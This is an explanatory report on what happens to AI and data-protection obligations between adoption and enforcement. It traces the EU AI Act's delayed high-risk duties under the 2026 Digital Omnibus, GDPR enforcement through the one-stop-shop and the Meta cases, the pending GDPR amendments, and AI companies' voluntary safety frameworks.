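# What happens to AI obligations between adoption and enforcement

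## What lies between adopting a rule and enforcing it?

Most rules for artificial intelligence are either laws, which legislatures pass and public authorities enforce, or voluntary commitments, which AI companies announce and carry out themselves. Adoption is the moment a legislature passes a law or a company announces a commitment. Enforcement means using powers to investigate, order changes or impose fines, and it usually comes months or years after adoption. In that interval, companies prepare, officials fill in missing detail, and the people who wrote the rule can still change it.

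Three cases show how much can change. The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which has bound companies since 2018 and has the longest enforcement record. The second is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which EU lawmakers amended in July 2026, before its duties on high-risk AI systems had begun to apply. The third is AI companies' own promises, made since 2023, to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and, in some cases, to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready.

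### Who makes an EU law, and who can change it

The European Commission is the EU's executive, and with few exceptions only it can propose a new law. Under the AI Act it also writes much of the follow-up detail and, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as large language models). The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, examines and amends each proposal and then votes on it. The Council of the EU does the same on behalf of the 27 national governments. Parliament and the Council have equal say, according to the European Commission's *Adopting EU law*, so a text becomes law only when both accept the same wording. They often agree on that wording in trilogues, informal meetings that also include the Commission. More than 85% of laws pass at the first reading or early in the second, according to the Council of the EU's *The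 ordinary legislative procedure*.

Changing an adopted law, even a single date in it, follows the same procedure as passing it. The Commission proposes an amending regulation, and Parliament and Council must both agree to it. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust certain articles and annexes on its own, but not the dates on which duties start to apply. So when the Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start later, it needed both legislatures to agree before 2 August 2026, when many of those duties would have become binding. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. The Commission had proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package in November 2025. Lawmakers split off the AI part and fast-tracked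 it, and the GDPR changes were still in negotiation when the AI amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### From the vote to the first possible fine

The AI Act took about three years to pass. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and European Sources Online gives the dates of the later steps. The Council agreed its general position in December 2022, and Parliament agreed its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached an informal deal that December, Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024, and the Council followed on 21 May. The Act was signed on 13 June and published in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, on 12 July. Writers date its adoption to March, May or June, depending on which step they mean. The Council's vote in May completed the adoption, since neither institution can legislate alone.

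An EU regulation enters into force on the date it sets or, if it sets none, 20 days after publication, and it does not have to be copied into national law, as EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations* explains. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Companies often do not have to comply with a regulation until later. *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that rules have legal effects from entry into force but become mandatory only on their date of applicability, or application date. A law can have several application dates.

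The AI Act's duties start to apply on different dates. Of the AI systems it permits, the Act regulates high-risk ones most strictly. A system is high-risk if it serves a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, or if it is a safety part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, covered by the laws in Annex I. The calendar below follows the Act as first enacted, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces.

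| Original date | Duties that start to apply | Powers that start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; duty to ensure staff's AI literacy | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose AI models; designation of national authorities | National fines |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk systems in Annex III; transparency duties; most other rules | Market surveillance; Commission fines on general-purpose model providers |
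| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems in Annex I products | Existing powers extend to these systems |

Under the EU's AI Act, duties and penalties start on different dates. The bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, but the chapter on penalties applied only from August, so for six months a company could break the law without risking a fine under it. The chapter that gives national authorities their powers of inspection was set to apply later still, from the Act's general start date of August 2026 (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025, *AI Act implementation timeline*). Companies that provide general-purpose models had a year between the start of their duties and the start of the Commission's power to fine them. Lawmakers wrote these gaps into the original text, so they do not count as delays.

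A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. But fining takes time. Before fining a general-purpose model provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond, and it must adopt further rules on the procedure, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

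Under grandfathering, lawmakers exempt some products already on the market from a rule, even after it starts to apply. For example, under the original Article 111, the high-risk duties would apply to a CV-screening tool first sold in 2025 only if its provider significantly changed the design on or after 2 August 2026. If the tool was meant for public authorities, the provider had to comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Providers of general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 got two more years to comply.

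### What a law still lacks when it passes

When it passed, the AI Act required high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it did not specify what level was appropriate, how to measure it, or which national office would check. Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Since 1985, EU lawmakers have limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Ombudsman describes.

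The main tool is the harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. In May 2023, a year before the AI Act passed, the Commission asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. When a standard is ready, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

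A provider may rely on its own reading of the law instead of a standard, but then it gets no presumption of conformity, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. That means more legal risk and sometimes more work. Under Article 43, a provider of a biometric system that has applied harmonised standards may assess the system itself. If no standard exists and the Commission has not issued a substitute (a "common specification"), the provider must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor approved by national authorities. A late standard can therefore force these providers to get an outside assessment. Makers of general-purpose models can sign a 2025 Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties, but it carries no presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*.

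The Commission also issues guidelines explaining how it reads the law. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists those it has published on the banned practices and on what counts as an AI system. The Commission can also make binding rules through delegated and implementing acts. A delegated act can add to a law or amend its non-essential parts, within limits the law sets, and Parliament or Council can object. An implementing act settles details that must be the same everywhere, usually after the Commission consults a committee of national representatives, as the European Commission's *Implementing acts* explains. These acts can also tighten a rule. For example, the AI Act lets the Commission use a delegated act to require outside assessment of hiring or credit-scoring systems, which their providers otherwise assess themselves.

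Each national government must also name at least one authority to approve the outside assessors and one to check AI systems on the market, give them enough money and skilled staff, and set national rules on penalties. These arrangements and the standards make up the administrative capacity that the law needs. The Act's original application dates were fixed, whether or not the standards and authorities were ready. When both ran late, a company could face a binding duty with no agreed way to meet it. Lawmakers gave this as a reason for amending the Act in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

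### How a voluntary commitment takes effect

A voluntary commitment involves fewer institutions. It begins with an announcement, often a joint one. For example, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) in May 2024. Each company then has to turn the promise into an internal policy. For the most capable models, this is usually a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

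Suppose a company promises in its framework to apply much tighter security to any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. That level of ability is a capability threshold, and the company doesn't have to act on this promise until it builds a model that reaches it. Unlike a law's application date, which arrives whether or not anyone is ready, a capability threshold takes effect only when somebody concludes that a model has crossed it, and the company that wants to release the model normally makes that decision.

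A company's own safety framework has no enforcement stage after adoption. The company wrote the rule, judges its own compliance, and can change the rule without anyone else's approval. Employees, customers, journalists and governments can object and damage the company's reputation, but the framework gives none of them the power to investigate or fine it. This matters most for a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready, because the company has the most to lose from keeping the promise when it applies. Under EU law, the Commission can make safety commitments legally binding if a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (the AI Act's category for the most capable models) offers them in talks with the AI Office.

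### When a change weakens a rule

An obligation can change in five ways after adoption, and the 2026 amendment contains four of them. Delay postpones the date a duty starts to apply, as happened for high-risk systems. Rewording alters what the duty requires. Companies once had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, and now they must take measures to support its development. Narrowing takes people or products out of a rule, as with the new definition of a "safety component", which leaves out AI that serves only convenience or efficiency. Addition creates a new duty, such as the ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The fifth, non-enforcement, does not change the text. The duty applies and an authority has the power to enforce it, but the authority does not act against breaches.

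A change weakens a rule in some respect if, compared with the adopted version, it narrows who is covered, reduces what they must do, delays when they must do it, or lightens the consequence of failing. One change can do several of these at once. Under the AI Act, the cut-off for exempting older high-risk systems was the same day as the application date, so postponing both also exempts more systems. An amendment can also weaken a rule in one respect and strengthen it in another, for example by delaying some duties and adding a ban. Reporting both effects is then more informative than reporting only the net effect.

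The comparison has to include other laws that bind the same company. The 2026 amendment allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties on a product where sector-specific law already gives equivalent protection. Removing the duplicate duties leaves the public just as well protected if the other law really is equivalent, but weakens protection if it falls short. Lawmakers said they meant to ease compliance without lowering protection, but whether they did depends on the results. A duty can be reduced without making people less safe if the part removed was doing no good, but somebody has to show this for each duty.

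Weakening a rule can also be a sensible correction, because lawmakers write rules before they know how those rules will work. The AI Act allows for this by requiring a yearly review of the banned practices and the high-risk list, a broader evaluation by August 2028, and an assessment of enforcement by August 2031. The ban on non-consensual sexual images clearly reflects learning, since lawmakers were responding to apps that had spread after the Act was adopted. The high-risk changes are harder to judge. Lawmakers revised those duties before they had ever applied, so there was experience of the burden of preparing for them but no evidence of how much harm they would have prevented.

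The table shows where the three cases stand. The AI Act's new dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Case | Adoption | Duties start | Enforcement can start | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | April 2016 | 25 May 2018 | 25 May 2018 | Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 |
| AI Act | May 2024 | In steps from 2 February 2025 | National fines from 2 August 2025; Commission fines from 2 August 2026 | July 2026 amendment moved high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
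| Voluntary commitments | From 2023; Seoul commitments in May 2024 | When a company's policy takes effect or a model reaches a threshold | No outside enforcer | Companies can revise their policies at any time |

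## What happened to the GDPR's obligations after 2016?

EU legislators left the GDPR almost unchanged for more than nine years after adopting it. Parliament gave its final approval on 14 April 2016, and the regulation entered into force that May. Companies had two years to prepare before it applied on 25 May 2018, and legislators did not move that date. Apart from corrections of drafting errors, a company had the same duties at the start of 2025 as on the day the regulation first applied, although the extent of enforcement varied.

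Under the GDPR, any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data needs one of six legal bases for doing so. These include consent, a contract, and "legitimate interest", which applies when the organisation or someone else needs to use the data and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that need. The organisation must also tell people what it does with their data, give them a copy on request, and report most data breaches to a regulator. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

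The GDPR still needed some national laws, mainly to equip each country's data protection authority. Many governments were late. Greece and Portugal passed their main laws in August 2019, fifteen months after the GDPR began to apply, and Slovenia took until December 2022. Until the Slovenian law took effect the next month, the country's authority could not impose GDPR fines, so companies there had GDPR duties for over four and a half years without facing the main penalty.

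### How a cross-border complaint becomes a fine

When a company handles data on people in several EU countries, one national authority leads the case for all of them under an arrangement called the one-stop-shop. This spares the company up to 27 parallel investigations and possibly contradictory rulings, but everyone else has to wait for the lead authority.

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint about Facebook with Austria's data protection authority. Facebook required users to accept new terms, which covered personalised advertising, or lose their accounts, and noyb argued that this was forced consent. The complaint went to the Data Protection Commission in Dublin because the lead authority is the one in the country where a company has its main EU establishment, which for Facebook is Ireland.

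The lead authority investigates and then sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. Ireland sent its draft on 6 October 2021, more than three years after the complaint. It proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million because Facebook had not explained its data use clearly. But it accepted Facebook's main defence, that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users and so did not require their consent.

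The other authorities have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". The lead authority either accepts an objection and revises the draft, or sends the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the heads of all the national authorities sit. The Board normally has one month, or two in complex cases, to decide by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority must follow its decision. Ten authorities objected to the Irish draft, but Ireland did not change its view of the contract. On 5 December 2022 the Board ruled that the contract did not justify personalised advertising and told Ireland to raise the fine.

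The Irish authority announced its final decision on 4 January 2023, four years and seven months after the complaint. It fined Facebook €210 million, about six times the maximum proposed in its draft decision, and fined Instagram €180 million in a parallel case. Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would appeal, and the Irish authority sued the Board for ordering it to investigate further. The EU's General Court dismissed that suit in January 2025.

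Meta took longer still to ask for consent. In April 2023 it switched its legal basis from contract to legitimate interest. Norway's regulator responded by temporarily banning the practice in Norway, and in October the Board had the ban extended to the whole European Economic Area. The next month Meta began asking European users to either consent to personalised advertising or pay for a subscription.

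noyb complained about Google on the same day in 2018, and that case took eight months. Google's Irish office did not yet control the processing in question, so no lead authority existed and the French regulator could act alone. It fined Google €50 million in January 2019, and France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020. The two complaints raised somewhat different legal questions, so one pair of cases can't settle the matter. But the law was the same in both, and it is hard to explain a difference of almost four years without the procedure and the choice of regulator.

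### Staff, backlogs and unpaid fines

The one-stop-shop sends a large share of the biggest cases to two small countries. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have their main EU establishments in Ireland, and Amazon's is in Luxembourg. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, counted 164 major cross-border cases that other authorities had referred to Ireland and found 98% of them unresolved. Matheson, a Dublin law firm that advises companies, also writes of "systematic failings" in cross-border enforcement, including slow complaint handling and inconsistent national procedures.

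The national data protection authorities' resources grew, though unevenly. In its first review of the GDPR, in June 2020, the European Commission reported that together they had 42% more staff and 49% larger budgets in 2019 than in 2016. It also warned that Ireland and Luxembourg needed more resources than their populations would suggest, because of the companies based there. By the second review, in July 2024, the authorities were receiving over 100,000 complaints a year. Since 2018, they had opened more than 20,000 investigations on their own initiative and imposed more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion, of which Ireland accounted for €2.8 billion. Authorities still told the Commission they were short of staff, especially those with technical expertise.

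The total has kept rising, and the law firm DLA Piper put it at €7.1 billion in January 2026. Much less has been collected, at least in Ireland, where the authority had received about €20 million of the more than €4 billion it had imposed, according to press reports that month. Under Irish law a company does not have to pay while its appeal is pending, and companies appealed all the largest fines. These appeals can take years. Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021 for not explaining clearly how it used people's data. In February 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that WhatsApp could challenge the Board's part in that decision, and sent the case back to the General Court to examine the substance.

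The low collection figure partly reflects how recent the largest fines are, and companies may still have to pay the fines they are appealing. But a company that can appeal for five years keeps the money during that time, and it may also continue the disputed practice if a court suspends the order to stop.

### Did the law change what companies do?

People who call the GDPR a slow success can point to changes that came without any fine. In June 2024 Meta postponed training its AI models on European users' public posts after the Irish authority asked it to wait. It went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices and an easier way to object. They can also point to the Facebook case, which ended in a much higher fine than the lead authority wanted because the other regulators used their powers under the law. And they can argue that the meaning of a new law becomes clear only through its first disputes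 and court rulings, which largely took up the GDPR's first five years.

The opposing argument is that most breaches go unpunished. noyb calculated from official statistics that only 1.3% of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. In its survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals, 74% thought an inspector would find relevant violations at an average company. noyb's work is bringing complaints, so it has an interest in this argument, and the 1.3% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because a regulator can resolve a complaint by getting the company to answer or delete something. The survey is harder to dismiss, because many respondents are responsible for compliance inside companies.

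Direct measurements of behaviour provide better evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR began to apply, websites cut their use of these vendors by 15% for EU users. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were scrutinising most.

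Companies acted quickly when they expected enforcement, and most reverted when little came, except where a regulator was paying attention. This evidence covers only websites in the first months, before any large fine. But together with the Facebook case, it suggests that the GDPR's obligations remained legally binding but were followed mainly where an authority was able and willing to enforce them. It doesn't support calling the whole law hollow or treating its large fines as proof that companies generally comply.

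### A repair to the procedure

EU lawmakers responded to slow enforcement mainly with a second law, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which regulates the authorities and leaves the GDPR's duties unchanged. The Commission proposed it in July 2023. Parliament adopted it on 21 October 2025, and the Council gave final approval on 17 November, according to CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*. It entered into force on 1 January 2026, but authorities don't have to follow it until 2 April 2027, as Arthur Cox (2025), another Irish law firm, notes.

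It sets common criteria for accepting a complaint, gives complainants and companies stronger procedural rights, and adds an early resolution mechanism for simpler disputes. Ordinary investigations should take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex. Ireland took 40 months to produce its Facebook draft, which is longer than even the extended limit.

The regulation will help slowly. It covers only cross-border complaints and investigations that begin after 2 April 2027, as Matheson explains, so the existing backlog stays under the old rules. It provides no additional staff, and its deadlines do not bind courts. Even if Ireland's authority had met the new deadline in the Facebook case, Meta could still have appealed for years. The first cases to test the regulation properly will probably not end before late 2028.

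### Relief on record-keeping

EU institutions also began to consider lighter duties while they sped up enforcement. The first proposal concerned the GDPR's requirement that organisations keep records of how they process personal data. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt unless their processing is more than occasional. In practice, few small companies benefit from the exemption, because almost any employer processes payroll data every month.

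In May 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt organisations with fewer than 750 employees unless their processing is likely to pose a high risk to people. The proposal was part of the Omnibus IV package, which extends relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones, known as small mid-caps. Parliament approved the negotiated package in November 2026. Under the agreed limits, a small mid-cap has fewer than 1,000 employees and up to €200 million in annual turnover, according to the European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The Council had yet to adopt the package.

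Lighter record-keeping requirements don't take any rights away from the people whose data a company holds, but they could make enforcement harder because inspectors usually start by asking for the records.

### What the Commission proposed in November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the first substantial changes to the GDPR's core provisions, in the data part of the Digital Omnibus (COM(2025) 837). The *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) describes them as "technical amendments" to make compliance cheaper, but several go well beyond that. The table summarises the main differences between the proposal and current law, drawing on a comparison by EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the proposal.

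| Subject | GDPR today | Commission proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Information about a person who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used | Not personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person by such means, even if another organisation can |
| Access requests | Company may refuse, or charge for, manifestly unfounded or excessive requests | Company may also refuse or charge if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data |
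| Automated decisions | Right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by machine, with exceptions | Such decisions permitted on listed grounds; the contract ground applies even if a human could decide |
| AI training | No AI-specific rule; the general legal bases apply | Legitimate interest named as a possible basis; conditional exemption for sensitive data left in datasets |
| Data breaches | Report within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely | Report within 96 hours, and only if a high risk is likely |

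The definition of personal data matters most, because every other duty depends on it. Suppose a hospital pseudonymises patients' results by replacing names with codes, keeps the list that links the two, and sends the coded results to a research company. Under the proposal, if the company has no realistic way to identify the patients, the results are not personal data when the company holds them. The company would not have to inform those patients, give them access to the results, or report a leak.

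The Commission's new definition of personal data draws largely on a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, according to *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, a note by the law firm Arendt. But in a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, said the wording went clearly beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept. They also objected to letting the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal, since this would give the EU's executive a say in what the law covers. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* summarises the opinion.

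The dispute over access requests is about motive, because people often want their data for purposes other than data protection. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. It reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal weakens employees' data rights. An employer could argue that a request was made for a pay dispute, not data protection. The proposal would also lower the burden of proof, so that a company would need only reasonable grounds to believe a request was excessive. The regulators accepted that some people abuse the right but rejected the idea that having another purpose should count as abuse.

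The proposal would make fully automated decisions easier to justify. A bank can already let software reject a loan application if that is "necessary" for a contract, but the applicant can argue that it was not necessary because an employee could have made the decision. The proposal would remove that argument. EDRi warns that this would make fully automated decisions normal in areas such as employment and credit. The regulators asked for clearer drafting but did not call for dropping the change.

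The AI provisions are more mixed. The EDPB had already accepted that legitimate interest can sometimes justify training a model on personal data, so the regulators thought a special article unnecessary. The Commission's version kept the balancing test, under which a person's rights can outweigh the company's interest, and added an unconditional right to object, which the GDPR does not generally provide. Developers would have to try to keep out sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to stop the data from appearing in outputs. The regulators welcomed this exemption for leftover sensitive data but wanted its scope clarified and its safeguards to apply throughout the system's life.

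They also supported the lighter breach-reporting duty, arguing that it would cut work without reducing protection. Their view carries some weight because they read the breach reports, but EDRi disagreed.

### The proposal in December 2026

The Council dropped much of the proposal within months, then restored part of it. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a draft on 20 February 2026 without the new definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) called for EDPB guidelines on pseudonymisation instead. It also tightened the rule on access requests, so that a company would have to demonstrate abusive intent, such as that of a person who provokes a refusal in order to demand compensation.

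In April the member states also opposed the AI-training article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By 21 May the Council's draft had dropped three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, by the count in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Unlike the AI Act amendment, the GDPR changes had no deadline. Cyprus could not secure agreement before its Council presidency ended, and Ireland took over in July.

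Governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) also lists simpler handling of "unfounded or excessive" requests and extra safeguards for sensitive data in AI development among the changes. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany had wanted an impact assessment first, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

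The AI-training article returned in that text under a new number, and readers disagree about its effect. Rudl describes it as allowing training on the existing basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. noyb expects to fight the provision in court, though, and judges might well read it more narrowly. noyb also says the Council's text merely refers to the GDPR's existing right to object, under which a company can refuse an objection if it shows compelling grounds. If so, people would get less protection on this point than the Commission had proposed.

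Parliament has no position yet. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores them on privacy. In October Rudl reported that Parliament expected to agree its position in February 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because on 7 December the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's internal negotiations had paused over divisions in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Talks with the Council cannot start until Parliament settles its position, so for now the GDPR's definition of personal data and its rules on access, automated decisions and AI training remain as adopted in 2016.

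## How long were the AI Act's high-risk rules delayed, and what does the delay do?

The AI half of the November 2025 package moved much faster than the GDPR half and became law in about eight months. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for AI in products covered by Annex I. Some effects will last much longer, because a system that goes on sale before the new start date can stay exempt until its design changes significantly.

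### From proposal to law in eight months

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. It had run several consultations that year, and the last call for evidence, which closed on 14 October, drew 513 responses. But it did not carry out an impact assessment, which normally compares policy options and their likely effects. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the amendments as technical and argues that there were no options worth comparing. That is hard to accept for the delay, which the Commission could at least have compared with a shorter one.

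Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March 2026, then sent the file back for talks with the Council instead of completing its first reading. Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Committee of the Regions, an advisory body of local and regional politicians, delivered its opinion on the proposal the next day.

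On 13 May the member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise and authorised a letter to Parliament promising that the Council would accept the agreed text if Parliament adopted it. Parliament adopted its final position on 16 June, and the Council completed the adoption by giving its approval on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, sixteen days before its publication. These dates come from the Official Journal of the European Union. A briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May as the adoption date, which may be a slip for 29 June.

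Governments kept the 2 August deadline in mind throughout. Member states' comments collected by the Council of the European Union show that Belgium supported the aim of Spain's proposal to add a new banned practice to the Act, but did not want the proposal to delay the Omnibus. Lawmakers also cut the wait between the amendment's publication and its entry into force from the usual twenty days to three. With the usual wait, the amendment would have taken effect on 13 August, and the high-risk duties would have applied for eleven days before it postponed them.

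### Which dates moved

The table compares the original dates with those in the amended Act.

| Rule | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Each country to have a regulatory sandbox running | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
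| Machine-readable marking by AI content generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 | None |

The first two rows cover most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Lawmakers postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, the requirements for those systems (such as good data, documentation and human oversight), and the duties of the companies that make or use them. Annex III includes certain uses of AI in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The duties for these uses were originally due two years after the Act entered into force and are now due three years and four months after.

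The gap between the two groups also shrank, from a year to eight months. Makers of Annex I products still have longer than providers of Annex III systems, as they did under the original calendar, which activemind.legal's *Article 113* reproduces. Lawmakers described the new gap as consistent with the old one but did not explain how they chose delays of 16 and 12 months.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test an AI system under an authority's supervision and guidance before selling it. The delay to the sandbox deadline gives governments more time to open sandboxes, but it could leave companies less time to use them. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a maker of hiring software there will have only four months to use it before the Annex III duties apply.

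Lawmakers agreed on a four-month grace period for marking AI-generated content, which applies to systems already on the market. The Commission had proposed six months and Parliament three. Newly launched generators had to mark their output from 2 August 2026, when the Act's other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system, also started (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The amendment did not move the dates for general-purpose AI models.

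### The start date that depended on standards

The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of help for companies, rather than to fixed dates. This help could be harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. The Annex III duties would start six months after the Commission formally decided that the help was adequate, and the Annex I duties twelve months after. If the decision came too late or never came, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

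If the Commission had made its decision on 1 October 2026, the duties would have started on 1 April 2027 for hiring software and on 1 October 2027 for lifts. If it had decided on 1 September 2027, six months' notice would have run until March 2028, so the duties for hiring software would have started on the latest permitted date, 2 December 2027. A decision could therefore bring the duties forward only if it came before 2 June 2027 for Annex III systems or before 2 August 2027 for Annex I products.

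Companies would have had to plan without knowing which of these dates applied. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (December 2025), a law firm's guide to the changes, pointed out that nobody knew when the standards would be ready, when the Commission would decide, or whether the Omnibus would pass. The firm advised clients to keep preparing for the high-risk rules.

In March 2026, Parliament deleted the mechanism that could have started the rules earlier and fixed the start dates at the latest ones the Commission's proposal allowed. It wanted legal certainty and no further delays, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The final law has the same dates, so companies got the longest delay the Commission had proposed.

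That possibility was probably small. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI had been published by October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Commission could have declared its own guidelines sufficient and started the countdown to the rules applying without standards. But it had asked for the delay partly because standards were missing, so it would have had little reason to hurry.

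Slow work on standards does not automatically push back a fixed date, but the Act's original dates were also fixed, and lawmakers moved them when the standards ran late. This time they added a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, asking the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time". They set deadlines for some guidance, including 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring systems after sale, but none for completing the standards. If important standards are still missing in mid-2027, companies will be able to make the same case for another postponement.

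### Why some systems will stay exempt

When the high-risk duties start, the grandfathering rule in Article 111(2) will exempt high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date. According to *Recital 177* of the original Act, lawmakers wanted to give companies time to adapt and let customers keep using what they had already bought.

In the 2024 text, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, the cut-off was 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The amended article ties the cut-off to the date when the high-risk chapter starts to apply. For Annex III systems, it therefore moves 16 months to 2 December 2027, the same delay as for the duties.

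For Annex I products, the exemption cut-off moves much further, by 24 months, although the duties move by only 12. Under the original Act, the duties were due to start in August 2027, but only systems on the market before August 2026 would have been exempt. The maker of an AI safety component for lifts that first goes on sale in March 2027 would therefore have had to comply from August 2027. The component is now exempt because the cut-off is 2 August 2028. The duties now start on the same day as the cut-off, which is tidier, but lawmakers did not mention the extra year in their recital on the exemption.

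Recital 39 of the amendment also clarifies what counts as being on the market. The date that matters is when the first unit of a "type and model" went on sale in the EU. If that sale was lawful and came before the cut-off, the provider can keep selling new units without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The Commission proposed this interpretation in almost the same words in November 2025. The 2024 text alone could have been read as exempting only the individual copies sold before the cut-off. A recital guides courts in interpreting an article but does not bind them as the article itself does.

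### Two CV-screening systems

Two imaginary companies make very similar systems that rank job applicants. Company A first sells its system in the EU on 15 November 2027, and Company B first sells its system there on 15 January 2028. Neither company changes its system's design afterwards.

| Situation | Company A's system | Company B's system |
|---|---|---|
| Under the original dates | Must comply from first sale | Must comply from first sale |
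| Sold to a private employer in 2028 | Exempt | Must comply |
| New copy sold to a private employer in 2032 | Exempt | Must comply |
| Intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 | Must comply from first sale |

Company B must manage risks, check its training data for bias, document the system and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Company A does not have to do any of this for private customers, even in 2032. The exemption also covers the employer, because Article 111(2) applies to "operators", which include organisations that use a system as well as those that provide it. The high-risk rules therefore require an employer using Company B's system to assign trained people to oversee it, but not an employer using Company A's. The AI Act's bans and other laws, including the GDPR and the rules against discrimination at work, apply in both cases.

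Both companies would have had the same duties under the original schedule, because both systems came out after August 2026. The postponement therefore gives Company A a lasting exemption but does not benefit Company B.

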